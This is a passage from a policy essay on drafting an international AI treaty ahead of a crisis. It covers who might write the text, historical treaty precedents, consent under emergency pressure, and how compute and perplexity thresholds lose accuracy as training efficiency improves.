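Academic lawyers could repair many of the faults in these drafts, and some want their profession to do more. Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (September 16, 2026) argues that technology leaders' own warnings about AI warrant urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Koh, a Yale professor who was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama, helped form the Oxford Process during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group brings together experts on how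 international law applies to cyber operations. Harvard Law School's *Protecting Human Rights in the Age of AI* reports that more than 100 leaders in the field signed each of the group's statements, on subjects such as health care and elections, and that the group planned to take up AI.

Statements like these are much quicker to produce than a treaty and need no ratification. They would also show treaty drafters which duties states already have, but they cannot create new ones. Lawyers need technical help with the hardest parts of an AI text. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, say that governments can constrain the development and deployment of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit, but whether they are right depends partly on engineering.

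AI safety institutes have some of that technical knowledge, and their international network is already working on shared methods of measurement and evaluation. They would be well suited to drafting the annexes, but not the articles that set out who gives orders to whom, because they are part of national governments and most countries don't have one.

AI companies know the most but also have the clearest conflict of interest. On July 2, 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a "simple framework" for advanced AI in the Financial Times. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, describe it as a US-led forum of governments, independent experts and others, and object that Altman did not mention the United Nations. They think governments should listen to companies but not let them set the terms. Chesterman has also observed that technology companies increasingly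 accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice. If he is right, reviewers should check how specific the duties in a company's draft are. A company that plans ahead for an AI disaster might well have a text ready before any government does.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, is a small example of industry rule-making. According to *From TCP/IP to MCP*, the wider community can contribute to the protocol, which may increase its input legitimacy. But the foundation that runs it caps the number of top-tier members and restricts representation on its governing board, which may reduce that legitimacy.

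Companies may also influence a text without writing any of it. Scher and colleagues used language models for some of their drafting, although a human reviewed everything. *Large Language Models and International Law* warns that widespread use of such models may tempt states and others to insert their preferred views into the training data. The firms that a treaty would restrain also build many of the models its drafters are likely to use. There is no evidence that anyone has slanted a treaty draft in this way, but delegations would be entitled to ask which models the drafters used and for what.

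The staff of an international organisation are probably the best placed to draft the text, as IAEA staff did in 1986, because all the members can hold them to account. Governments have been unwilling to pay for such a staff for AI. Chesterman writes that when they discussed the matter at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution.

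Chesterman and Hall propose starting with a coalition of committed states, scientific bodies, civil society and responsible companies, and letting it build legitimacy over time. They argue that waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis, and that the United States and China should not be able to hold up the process at the outset. This is a sensible way to get a draft written, but it does less to solve the problem they raise, that most states will import rules they had no voice in making. Their examples of countries that could build momentum include the United Kingdom, Japan, India and the Gulf states, but none from Africa or Latin America.

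### Two private drafts that reached the United Nations

Private authorship need not disqualify a treaty text. Leila Sadat, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, has worked for almost two decades on a treaty about crimes against humanity, which are widespread or systematic attacks on civilians, such as mass murder or deportation. States have had a treaty on genocide since 1948 but none devoted to these crimes. According to WashU Law's *Professor Sadat’s Crimes Against Humanity Initiative Reached a Historic Milestone*, her initiative began in 2008 with a steering committee of leading scholars and practitioners. In *Towards a New Treaty on Crimes Against Humanity*, Sadat (2025) told European government lawyers that the initiative published a complete model convention in August 2010.

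The UN's International Law Commission then wrote a text of its own. Just Security's *Overview of the ILC Draft Articles for a Crimes Against Humanity Convention*, by the Commission member who led the work, gives the sequence:

1. He proposed the subject in 2012-2013, and the Commission took it up in 2014.
2. Between 2015 and 2017 he submitted three reports with suggested articles, which he based on state practice, existing treaties and court decisions. The Commission refined them and sent a full draft to governments.
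3. Over nearly two years, 38 states, seven international organisations and more than 700 other groups and individuals sent written comments.
4. The Commission revised the draft and in 2019 sent the General Assembly a preamble, 15 articles and an annex.

Progress then slowed, as the title of a law journal article, *Little Progress in the Sixth Committee on Crimes Against Humanity* (2022), indicates. The treaty's supporters needed six years to get a decision in the Sixth Committee, where the General Assembly discusses legal questions. In December 2024 the Assembly agreed to hold a negotiating conference. Under its resolution, the talks will be based on the Commission's articles and a compilation of amendments from governments. The International Commission of Jurists' *Development of the Crimes Against Humanity Convention* lists preparatory sessions in January 2026 and April 2027, and the conference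 itself in 2028 and 2029.

The private model convention seems to have done more to get the subject onto the agenda than to supply the wording. The university credits Sadat's initiative with inspiring the Commission's articles. Sadat was more modest on the Just Security podcast, saying that the Commission "picked up this call for a treaty" and drafted its own text. Private experts are still involved through a 38-member study group at ABILA, the American Branch of the International Law Association. The group has completed fourteen papers, mostly proposed amendments, and sent some of them to governments as early as October 2025.

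In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude the talks. Four organisations of lawyers, doctors and scientists then set up a group to draft the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention as an example of what the resulting treaty could look like. Weiss (2011), in *Taking the Law Seriously*, recalls that he and the other drafters wanted to show that a treaty was feasible and did not expect their document to become one. Some of them played sceptics to test it.

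Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted a revised version to the UN in 2007, ten years after the original. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008), the two ambassadors called it "a work in progress" and said they were not suggesting that a real treaty would replicate it. Square brackets marked points on which the drafters disagreed or saw alternatives. The text also referred to a verification annex that it did not include.

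The model nuclear weapons convention had broad political support. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, called it "a good point of departure" in 2008. The following year, 124 governments, including China, India and Pakistan, voted for a resolution urging immediate negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention. Costa Rica and Malaysia presented the model again to a UN working group in 2013, according to the UN record.

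But the treaty that states adopted in 2017 did not follow the model. The model set out five phases of disarmament over fifteen years, with detailed verification. It would enter into force only after every nuclear-armed state and at least forty others had ratified it, so any one nuclear power could have blocked it forever. In the early 2010s many governments and campaigners decided to seek a ban without those powers. In 2016 the General Assembly called for negotiations on an instrument "to prohibit nuclear weapons, leading towards their total elimination", and did not make the model the basis for talks. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and the negotiators, who had no warheads to dismantle, had little use for a fifteen-year schedule for doing so. Costa Rica's ambassador chaired the conference and circulated its first draft in May 2017, and 122 states voted for the final text on July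 7. It bans the weapons outright, leaves most details of disarmament for later and needed only fifty ratifications to enter into force.

The two cases diverged after the private drafters had finished. For crimes against humanity, an official body took over the subject, rewrote the text and revised it in response to governments' comments, so the Assembly had a text it could name as the basis for talks when it eventually opened them. For nuclear weapons, governments circulated and praised the model, but no UN body reworked it into a text of its own. A UN document number is weak evidence of a draft's standing, since it may mean only that one or two member states asked the UN to circulate the draft.

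But official redrafting might not have saved the nuclear model. The Commission took its definition of crimes against humanity from the Rome Statute, which 125 states have joined, and left the contentious question of a monitoring body to governments. The nuclear model required nine governments to give up what they saw as the basis of their security. Unlike a protocol on reporting AI incidents, a halt on advanced AI training is closer to the nuclear model than to the Commission's articles. Its drafters should probably expect governments to keep the aim and discard most of the text.

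The Commission's route is also slow. If the conference finishes on schedule, nineteen years will have passed since Sadat's model convention. Much of that delay came from governments that were in no hurry, so an emergency could shorten it. But a crisis leaves no time for two years of written comments, so any comments have to be collected beforehand.

### Consent when there is no time

Critics of prepared texts worry that the drafters' choices will become law mainly because nobody has time to reopen them. In ordinary negotiations, a state that dislikes an article can consult its ministries, find allies and propose changes. In an emergency, states outside the drafting group may get a finished text and a few days to accept or reject it. Small delegations suffer most from this. Poorer states experienced something similar after the 2008 financial crisis, when larger economies settled the response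 largely without them.

The usual reply is that a draft binds no one until states consent to it, whoever wrote it. States do have this protection. Luxembourg, for example, could easily stay out of the 1986 assistance convention, which mostly offered help and had no penalty for refusing.

An AI text would be harder to refuse if, like MIRI's, it threatened outsiders with sanctions, the loss of AI chips or even attack. International law gives them limited protection against such pressure. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, but a government that signs to keep its supply of AI chips has legally consented. Developing countries tried to extend the rule to economic and political pressure during the Convention's negotiation in the 1960s, but had to settle for a separate declaration condemning it.

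The UN Security Council can also bind states without their consent. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it ordered every UN member to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. It took some of these duties from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified. Wording that a few diplomats had prepared before the attacks thus bound nearly every state, including those that had chosen not to join the treaty. The Council could do the same with an AI text unless one of its five permanent members vetoed it.

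The reply holds for a treaty that offers assistance and information exchange, but it becomes much weaker as the consequences of refusing grow more serious. It also applies only when a state joins, since a body like the Executive Council MIRI proposes could later change the terms for every party.

Still, the problem behind this objection comes from the emergency rather than the draft. Without a prepared text, officials from two or three powerful governments would probably write one over a weekend, and everyone else would have even less chance to influence it. An AI emergency may not allow even the six weeks that governments had in 1986 to study the nuclear accident conventions. Early drafting can give outsiders time that they would not have in a crisis, provided that the drafters let them take part.

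Drafters could make the text more legitimate by publishing it, inviting written comments from every government and answering them, as the Commission did. They could also print unresolved objections beside the relevant article, so that delegates who arrive late can quickly see what other countries disliked. Articles that impose substantial burdens could expire, perhaps two years after adoption, unless renewed at a conference where every party has a vote. States that had no time to read these articles during the emergency would then be accepting them only temporarily.

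### China and the Global South

China has shown that a determined government can quickly put its own text before others. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. President Xi presented the organisation as China's answer to the call of the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Eight more countries joined shortly afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

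Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, describes WAICO as multilateral but "devised and so far executed by one state, China". The agreement covers only civilian AI. It aims, among other things, to narrow the gap in access to the technology, align national rules and standards, and address risks together. Any state can apply to join. Decisions need consensus or, failing that, two-thirds of the members present and voting, so China has no formal veto. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and two of three members would make a quorum. Magliveras warns that WAICO could then effectively become a bilateral arrangement.

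He also thinks WAICO's work could shape a later UN treaty, because the UN's scientific panel on AI could hardly ignore that work if it had to draft a legal instrument. WAICO is therefore a possible author of a prepared text, and no private group can match its permanent staff, headquarters and dozens of supporting governments.

Support for WAICO's claim to represent developing countries is mixed. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang argues that equal votes would give these countries leverage against technologically advanced states. Huang also proposes a technology transfer fund and an advisory council that would give affected communities, developers and governments an equal voice. The agreement that states signed creates only a governing Council and a Secretariat, although the Council can add other bodies. Asia Times argues that countries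 used to taking rules from others should engage with an invitation to help write them, but leaves open whether WAICO will become another place where a rising power sets the terms.

India's World reports that no Western government has joined WAICO and that none is likely to. By contrast, GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, while China was absent. It also finds that the narrow range of like-minded states raises doubts about the treaty's democratic legitimacy. According to Magliveras, nobody had ratified the convention by August 2026, not even those with the most influence over its wording.

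A text that the United States and China wrote together would solve the problem of rival camps but leave most of the Global South outside. China has its own leading AI companies and would share control over the rules, unlike Kenya or Bangladesh. Most Global South countries also have different priorities. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) finds that their governments increasingly see AI as a practical tool for development and better public services. They would have reason to fear a treaty that restricted chips and contained only general promises about sharing benefits.

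Stronger promises might not reassure the countries that receive them. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that even if states negotiated an agreement in good faith after an AI crisis, it could run into trouble over whether the benefit-sharing promises would be kept. Once the fear had faded, the rich countries would already have their restrictions in place and less reason to provide the benefits promised in return. A prepared text could deal with this by making limits on chip sales to a country lapse if it does not receive the promised access to AI services.

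China's public support for inclusive negotiations is also an uncertain guide to what it would sign. It voted in 2009 for talks on a nuclear weapons convention but stayed away when talks on a ban were held in 2017. The same caution applies to any large UN vote in favour of an AI treaty, because supporting negotiations commits a government to very little.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would be a reasonable place to collect governments' comments on a draft, whoever wrote it. The Dialogue cannot produce binding law, as Magliveras notes, but collecting comments doesn't require that power. China and the United States could both take part without conceding anything, and so could the many countries that belong to neither WAICO nor the Council of Europe. The Dialogue is due to meet next in New York in 2027.

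## How quickly technical provisions go out of date

Governments that comment on a draft in 2027 might not need it until 2030 or later. By then, its statement of purpose would probably still be usable, but a limit on training computation could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Which provisions last

Broad prohibitions can outlive the technology that prompted them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas in war, along with "analogous liquids, materials or devices". German chemists discovered the first nerve agents about a decade later, and the ban covered them without amendment.

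Lists of specific items need more upkeep than general bans. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, and it lists particular chemicals for inspectors to track. Novichok nerve agents were not on the list when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The general ban already covered them, but members did not agree to add them to the list until November 2019, and the new entries took effect in June 2020.

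Numerical limits can go out of date even faster. In 1996 American companies needed a licence to sell computers that could perform more than 7 billion theoretical operations a second to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. By 2002 the US government had raised the limit to 190 billion, because much faster machines had become common.

Some verification methods go out of date faster than others. Counting the chips in a building will be useful for as long as developers need chips in buildings, but a device that reads a chip's activity may fail when the chip's design changes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. They thought that in less than two years engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor, which sits beside an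 AI chip and checks its work. A text written now should therefore state what inspectors must be able to establish, such as that a data centre is not doing a large training run, and leave the equipment to an annex.

Only the threshold row below comes from a calculation. The other lifetimes are rough judgements.

| Kind of provision | Example | What makes it out of date | Likely life |
|---|---|---|---|
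| Purposes and institutions | A duty to warn other countries; a council of the parties | Changes in what states want or in their relative power | Decades |
| Definitions based on effects | An AI system outside its operator's control | A kind of harm nobody imagined | Ten years or more |
| Definitions based on technology | "AI chip", "training run" | New designs and methods | Two to five years |
| Lists of controlled items | Chip models, research topics | New products and discoveries | One to two years |
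| Numerical thresholds | 10²⁴ FLOP of training | More efficient training | One to four years until ten times too high |
| Verification methods | Cameras, inspections, devices beside the chips | New hardware and ways of hiding work | Decades for physical inspection, a few years for most devices |

### How fast a compute threshold decays

Suppose negotiators ban training runs above T FLOP because a run of that size can produce a capability they consider dangerous. Developers then find better methods, and each year the same capability takes g times less computation. After t years, the threshold that catches it is:

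T ÷ gᵗ

A limit that stays at T is by then too high by a factor of gᵗ. To find out when the error reaches some factor k, set gᵗ equal to k and solve for t:

t = ln k ÷ ln g

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a fixed limit is ten times too high after 2.303 ÷ 1.099 years, or about 2.1 years.

Scher and colleagues cite the threefold rate. In a widely used measurement published in 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their margin of error ran from five to fourteen months, so g could be as high as 5.3 or as low as 1.8.

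The next table applies this range to the MIRI draft, which bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring above 10²² FLOP. The last row is hypothetical.

| Yearly improvement (g) | What the ban would have to be after two years | Years until the ban is ten times too high | Years until an unmonitored run can match today's 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 | 4.2 |
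| 5.3 | 3.6 × 10²² | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²² | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The draft appeared in November 2025, so at the threefold rate its training limit is already about three times too high. Scher and colleagues expected this and warn that a model trained at the limit when the agreement takes effect may be much more capable than one trained at the same limit today.

The draft's limit on unregistered chips becomes less effective over time in the same way. A cluster of 16 H100s needs about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency triples each year, then two years from now the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 80 days.

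MIRI's proposed ban on research into better training methods is meant to lower g, the yearly rate of improvement. If the ban cut that rate to 1.2 times a year, the threshold would take more than twelve years to become ten times too high. But the ban would have no effect until the agreement was in force, so the threshold in a text drafted in advance would go out of date at the full rate until then. That is a good reason to leave the threshold in brackets until the week of adoption.

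A threshold from US law gives a rough check on the formula. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and California used the same figure in SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI. At a threefold annual rate, that threshold would have been ten times too high by the end of 2025. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, began recommending 10²⁵ in June 2026. It also reports a December 4 statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The timing fits the formula well, although neither government chose 10²⁶ to mark a measured level of danger.

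David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made the opposite complaint on November 30. He said that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers and was about 100 times below the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks and McCandlish want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to identify the largest developers has to rise as they buy more chips, while one meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall. Drafters should record a threshold's purpose so that the people who update it later know whether to raise or lower it.

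### Why g is uncertain

The 2024 measurement predates a sudden acceleration in AI progress. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text, the task used in the first stage of training (pretraining), about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs may explain part of that, so g has not necessarily risen sevenfold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds an earlier acceleration in April 2024, after which the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast.

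Anthropic's disclosure also suggests a rate above three. The largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a Claude model beat their results a year or so later with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the saving was at least fivefold. This comparison is loose because it is between different companies, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

Epoch AI has a more careful method. It combines the trend in its capability index with data on training computation to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better software. Most companies keep that data secret. A treaty body would need it to update a threshold, so the treaty text should give the body a right to collect it.

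Training efficiency may also improve at different rates for large and small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 4 times more efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP. If many improvements are like this, a small hidden project gains less from them than the formula implies, and a low compute threshold remains effective for longer.

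How much a tenfold error matters depends on the safety margin in the original number. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computation, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. One reply estimated that reproducing Claude Fable 5.0 would take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with this year's better methods. That estimate rests on guesses about Anthropic's training, but it is 100 times the threshold for MIRI's ban. 16 H100s would need about 200 years to reach it. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a hundredfold margin disappears in 4.2 years. A treaty that set its limit at 10²⁶ to spare existing companies would start with no margin.

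### Why a 13-fold fall in cost is a different quantity

Epoch AI also estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), that the price of using a finished model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is a different quantity from g, which concerns the computation needed to train a model. If g were 13, a threshold would be ten times too high in less than eleven months.

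The price of an answer depends on how much text the model produces, how many operations each word takes, what the chips cost to run and how much profit the seller adds. Cheaper chips and stronger competition lower the price without changing how many FLOP training requires. The price can even fall while training computation rises, because developers often train a small model on far more data than would be efficient for its size. This uses extra computation once but makes every later answer cheaper.

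The cost figure is useful for a different provision, a rule on who may use a dangerous model, which has to keep up with how many people can afford to run one. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. This 750-fold fall is much faster than the average, so drafters should not treat 13 as a constant either.

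### What the formula leaves out

Users can make a model more capable after training by letting it use more computation. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and a hundredfold increase in the computation spent on these steps has often raised a model's score on hard problems from about 20% to 80%. A model that passed an inspection could therefore become dangerous without further training. If a treaty requires safety tests, it should specify how much computation the model may use during them, and that figure will need updating too.

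Several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could also carry out a large training run together, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Companies normally have little reason to do this because one big site works better, but a treaty would give cheaters a reason. An exemption for small data centres that looks harmless when drafted may be the main loophole a few years later. MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they work on the same task, but inspectors would still have to discover the connection.

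A limit that counts hardware in H100-equivalents becomes ambiguous when new chips speed up some number formats more than others. Chips can do arithmetic with 16-bit numbers or, faster and less precisely, with 8-bit ones. In the discussion of backslashN's post, one commenter noted that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, while older chips are usually twice as fast. A Rubin chip therefore counts as more than twice as many H100s in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The MIRI annex that is supposed to define AI chips would have to specify which format to use, and it would need revising when the next format arrived.

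A treaty text can also go out of date when models gain abilities that its drafters did not foresee. A text that covers cyberattacks and biological weapons may not cover the abilities that come next, and the people who build the models do not know what those will be. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next stage of pretraining progress to bring transformative capabilities, but admits that he does not know what they will be and that his company may not be testing for them.

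### Whether a capability measure would last longer

Since computation is a poor guide to what a model can do, drafters might limit capability directly. Ordinary benchmarks are a bad way to set such a limit because models soon score close to the maximum. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their results. If a treaty had defined dangerous AI by a score on such a test, the definition would soon have failed to distinguish between frontier models.

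Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that has no such ceiling in sight. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The tester splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), notes the probability p that the model gave to each one before seeing it, and averages the results:

log-perplexity = average of −ln p

Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that gave every token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Pachocki published the scores of 13 OpenAI models and suggested that developers adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning, currently one of the main ways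 to check what the model is doing.

A perplexity limit suits a treaty because efficiency gains in pretraining do not weaken it. Better training methods let developers build stronger models without exceeding a compute threshold, but a model at the perplexity limit would be about as capable whichever method was used. Developers can also monitor perplexity during training and stop before they cross the limit.

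Anthropic's chief science officer replied twelve days after the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan also argues that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

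Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how quickly a perplexity limit would go out of date. Using 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he modelled how scores on Epoch AI's capability index depended on perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. At most, a limit would therefore cut progress to about half its original speed, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' unpublished models, or would hold if a limit forced everyone to concentrate on the later stages of training.

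The step from GPT-4o to o3 suggests it might not. OpenAI made that 22-point gain in about eleven months, when it would have taken more than three years at Ivanov's average rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on pretraining scores set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time, but would have stopped the models of 2026, which owe much more to pretraining. How long such a rule lasts depends on which stage of training improves next, and drafters cannot know that.

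Perplexity limits are also hard to apply across companies, which split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that comparing perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Testers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test texts, but they worry more about cheating. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might argue for months about subtler ones.

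Larsen and colleagues also fear that under a perplexity limit, companies would keep discovering better methods and save them up, so capabilities would jump when someone relaxed or broke the limit. They still think the limit would do more good than harm, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance and the parties kept amending the standard.

A perplexity threshold would probably stay current longer than a compute threshold in years like 2026, but rival governments would find it much harder to verify. Inspectors can estimate training computation from chips and electricity. To measure perplexity, they have to run the model or trust someone who has, and China has resisted giving outsiders anything close to that access. A treaty between competing governments would therefore still need a compute limit, perhaps using perplexity to help decide when to change it.

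### The British pandemic influenza bill

In national law, British officials adapted a bill drafted for an influenza pandemic to respond to COVID-19. They had prepared the draft Pandemic Influenza Bill after Exercise Cygnus, a government rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic in October 2016 that involved about 950 people. The draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. Ministers introduced that bill, which was more than 300 pages long, on March 19, 2020, and it became law six days later.

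The parts that fitted dealt with problems any severe pandemic would cause, mainly staff shortages and a large number of deaths. Regulators could quickly register retired nurses and other health workers. Doctors and registrars could handle deaths with less paperwork, courts could hold more hearings by video, and local councils could suspend some of their duties to provide care.

British planners had assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic flu virus from spreading, so they prepared mostly to cope with its effects. The UK's official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The draft was not written for months in which the government ordered most people to stay at home and paid the wages of millions. Ministers announced the wage scheme on March 20, the day after they introduced the bill, and the Act gave the tax authority power to run it.

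Other parts were never used or were misused. England never used the clauses that would have let one doctor, instead of two, approve detaining a patient under mental health law. In May 2020 prosecutors in England and Wales reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act and found that all of them were wrong. Police had used a power meant for potentially infectious people against people who showed no sign of being infectious.

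The lockdowns in England and Wales rested on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Parliament had rewritten the relevant part in 2008, partly because of the International Health Regulations that followed SARS. The revision let ministers make regulations against "infection or contamination" of any kind, and in an emergency they could do so before Parliament voted. Boris Johnson announced the first lockdown on March 23, 2020, and the English regulations took effect on March 26. The Coronavirus Act 2020 also contained powers over gatherings and premises, but ministers did not use them for England's lockdowns. Scotland and Northern Ireland had no equivalent of the 1984 powers, so the Coronavirus Act supplied them.

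The draft saved time, since nobody could have written 300 pages of workable law in March 2020. But the most drastic measures came from a broad power whose drafters had not tried to predict which disease it would be used against. A broad power is also harder to control. Ministers used this one to close much of the economy, often with rules that took effect before Parliament voted on them. A single government with a large majority could add whatever the draft lacked within days. Filling gaps in an AI treaty would take longer because dozens of governments would have to negotiate the changes.

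### Ways to keep a text current

Drafters can state purposes instead of numbers, as the 1984 Act does with infection. Such wording lasts, but the people it binds cannot easily tell what it allows. Two governments could disagree in good faith about which work falls under MIRI's ban on work that would "materially advance toward ASI". A better arrangement, which MIRI's draft partly adopts, is to let the purpose define the duty and use a numerical threshold as a presumption. A developer above the threshold then has to show that its work is safe, and a developer below it can still be in breach.

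Another remedy is to let a technical body set the numbers that the treaty leaves blank. The Montreal Protocol does this by letting a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without new ratifications. The drawback is that states accept rules they have not yet seen, from people they may not trust. If the United States and China both have a veto, as they would under the MIRI draft, the body may also fail to agree on new numbers as the old ones go out of date.

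The text could instead lower the threshold automatically at a set rate. Even a wrong rate is much better than none. If drafters assume threefold improvement a year and the true figure is 5.3, their threshold will be about 3 times too high after two years, while a fixed threshold would be 28 times too high. However, an automatic rule would keep lowering the threshold after this stopped making sense. At a threefold rate, the threshold for MIRI's ban would fall to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five years. 16 H100s could reach that in three days, so many ordinary research projects would be illegal.

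Scheduled redrafting can keep technical provisions up to date. To keep a threshold accurate within a factor of two, specialists would have to revise it every seven or eight months if the yearly improvement is threefold, and every five months if it is 5.3-fold. Provisions on purposes and institutions could wait several years. For every revision, someone has to collect new data and get officials in several capitals to accept the result. Governments rarely fund such work for many years when the emergency may never come. Each revision also gives a government that dislikes another part of the text a chance to reopen that part.

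Expiry dates force a decision when nobody would otherwise make one. Most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers were to lapse after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. But members could only accept or reject the temporary provisions as a whole, which made it hard to drop a bad clause while keeping a useful one. A treaty could let its numerical limits expire separately from the duties they belong to. It would then need a fallback limit, because a ban on training above a threshold would have no effect once the threshold expired. If the fallback were stricter, such as half the old limit, governments that wanted a looser limit would have a reason to negotiate before the deadline, but any government that preferred the stricter limit could get it by refusing to agree.

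## Whether a known text provokes opposition before the crisis

Revising a text regularly keeps it current, but each new version also draws opponents' attention to it again. Drafters therefore have to decide how much of the text to publish and how early.

### How publication can hurt or help

People can often see what they would lose by reading a published treaty article, but not from a general call to regulate AI. A cloud company can work out from the MIRI draft which data centres it would have to register, and a chip designer can see that officials might forbid its next product. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Most of the burden of an AI treaty would fall on a few companies and governments, while everyone would share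 the benefit of a lower risk.

Opponents can use the extra time to get legislators to promise never to ratify the treaty, or to ask friendly governments to weaken the wording. They can also prepare to evade the rules. For example, MIRI's registration rule gives anyone who wants to continue training AI in secret a reason to buy chips now and hide them.

On the other hand, publication lets outsiders find mistakes while there is time to fix them. MIRI's drafters had to defend their 16-chip limit because a critic checked the arithmetic. That argument is much easier to have on an internet forum than with a foreign delegation during an emergency. Publication also makes ideas familiar, as Kingdon's account of "softening up" suggests. Officials who have been reading about a duty for five years are less likely to dismiss it as outlandish.

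States may also find it easier to agree while they don't know whom the rules will bind. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people behind this "veil of uncertainty" have a reason to choose fair rules, because they cannot predict how the rules will affect them. Before an AI accident, no government knows whether it will have to give a warning or need to receive one. Afterwards every government knows, and the one responsible will want a weak duty to report. The argument is much weaker for a limit on training, because the United States and China already know that they would have to stop the most work.

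### A break-even calculation

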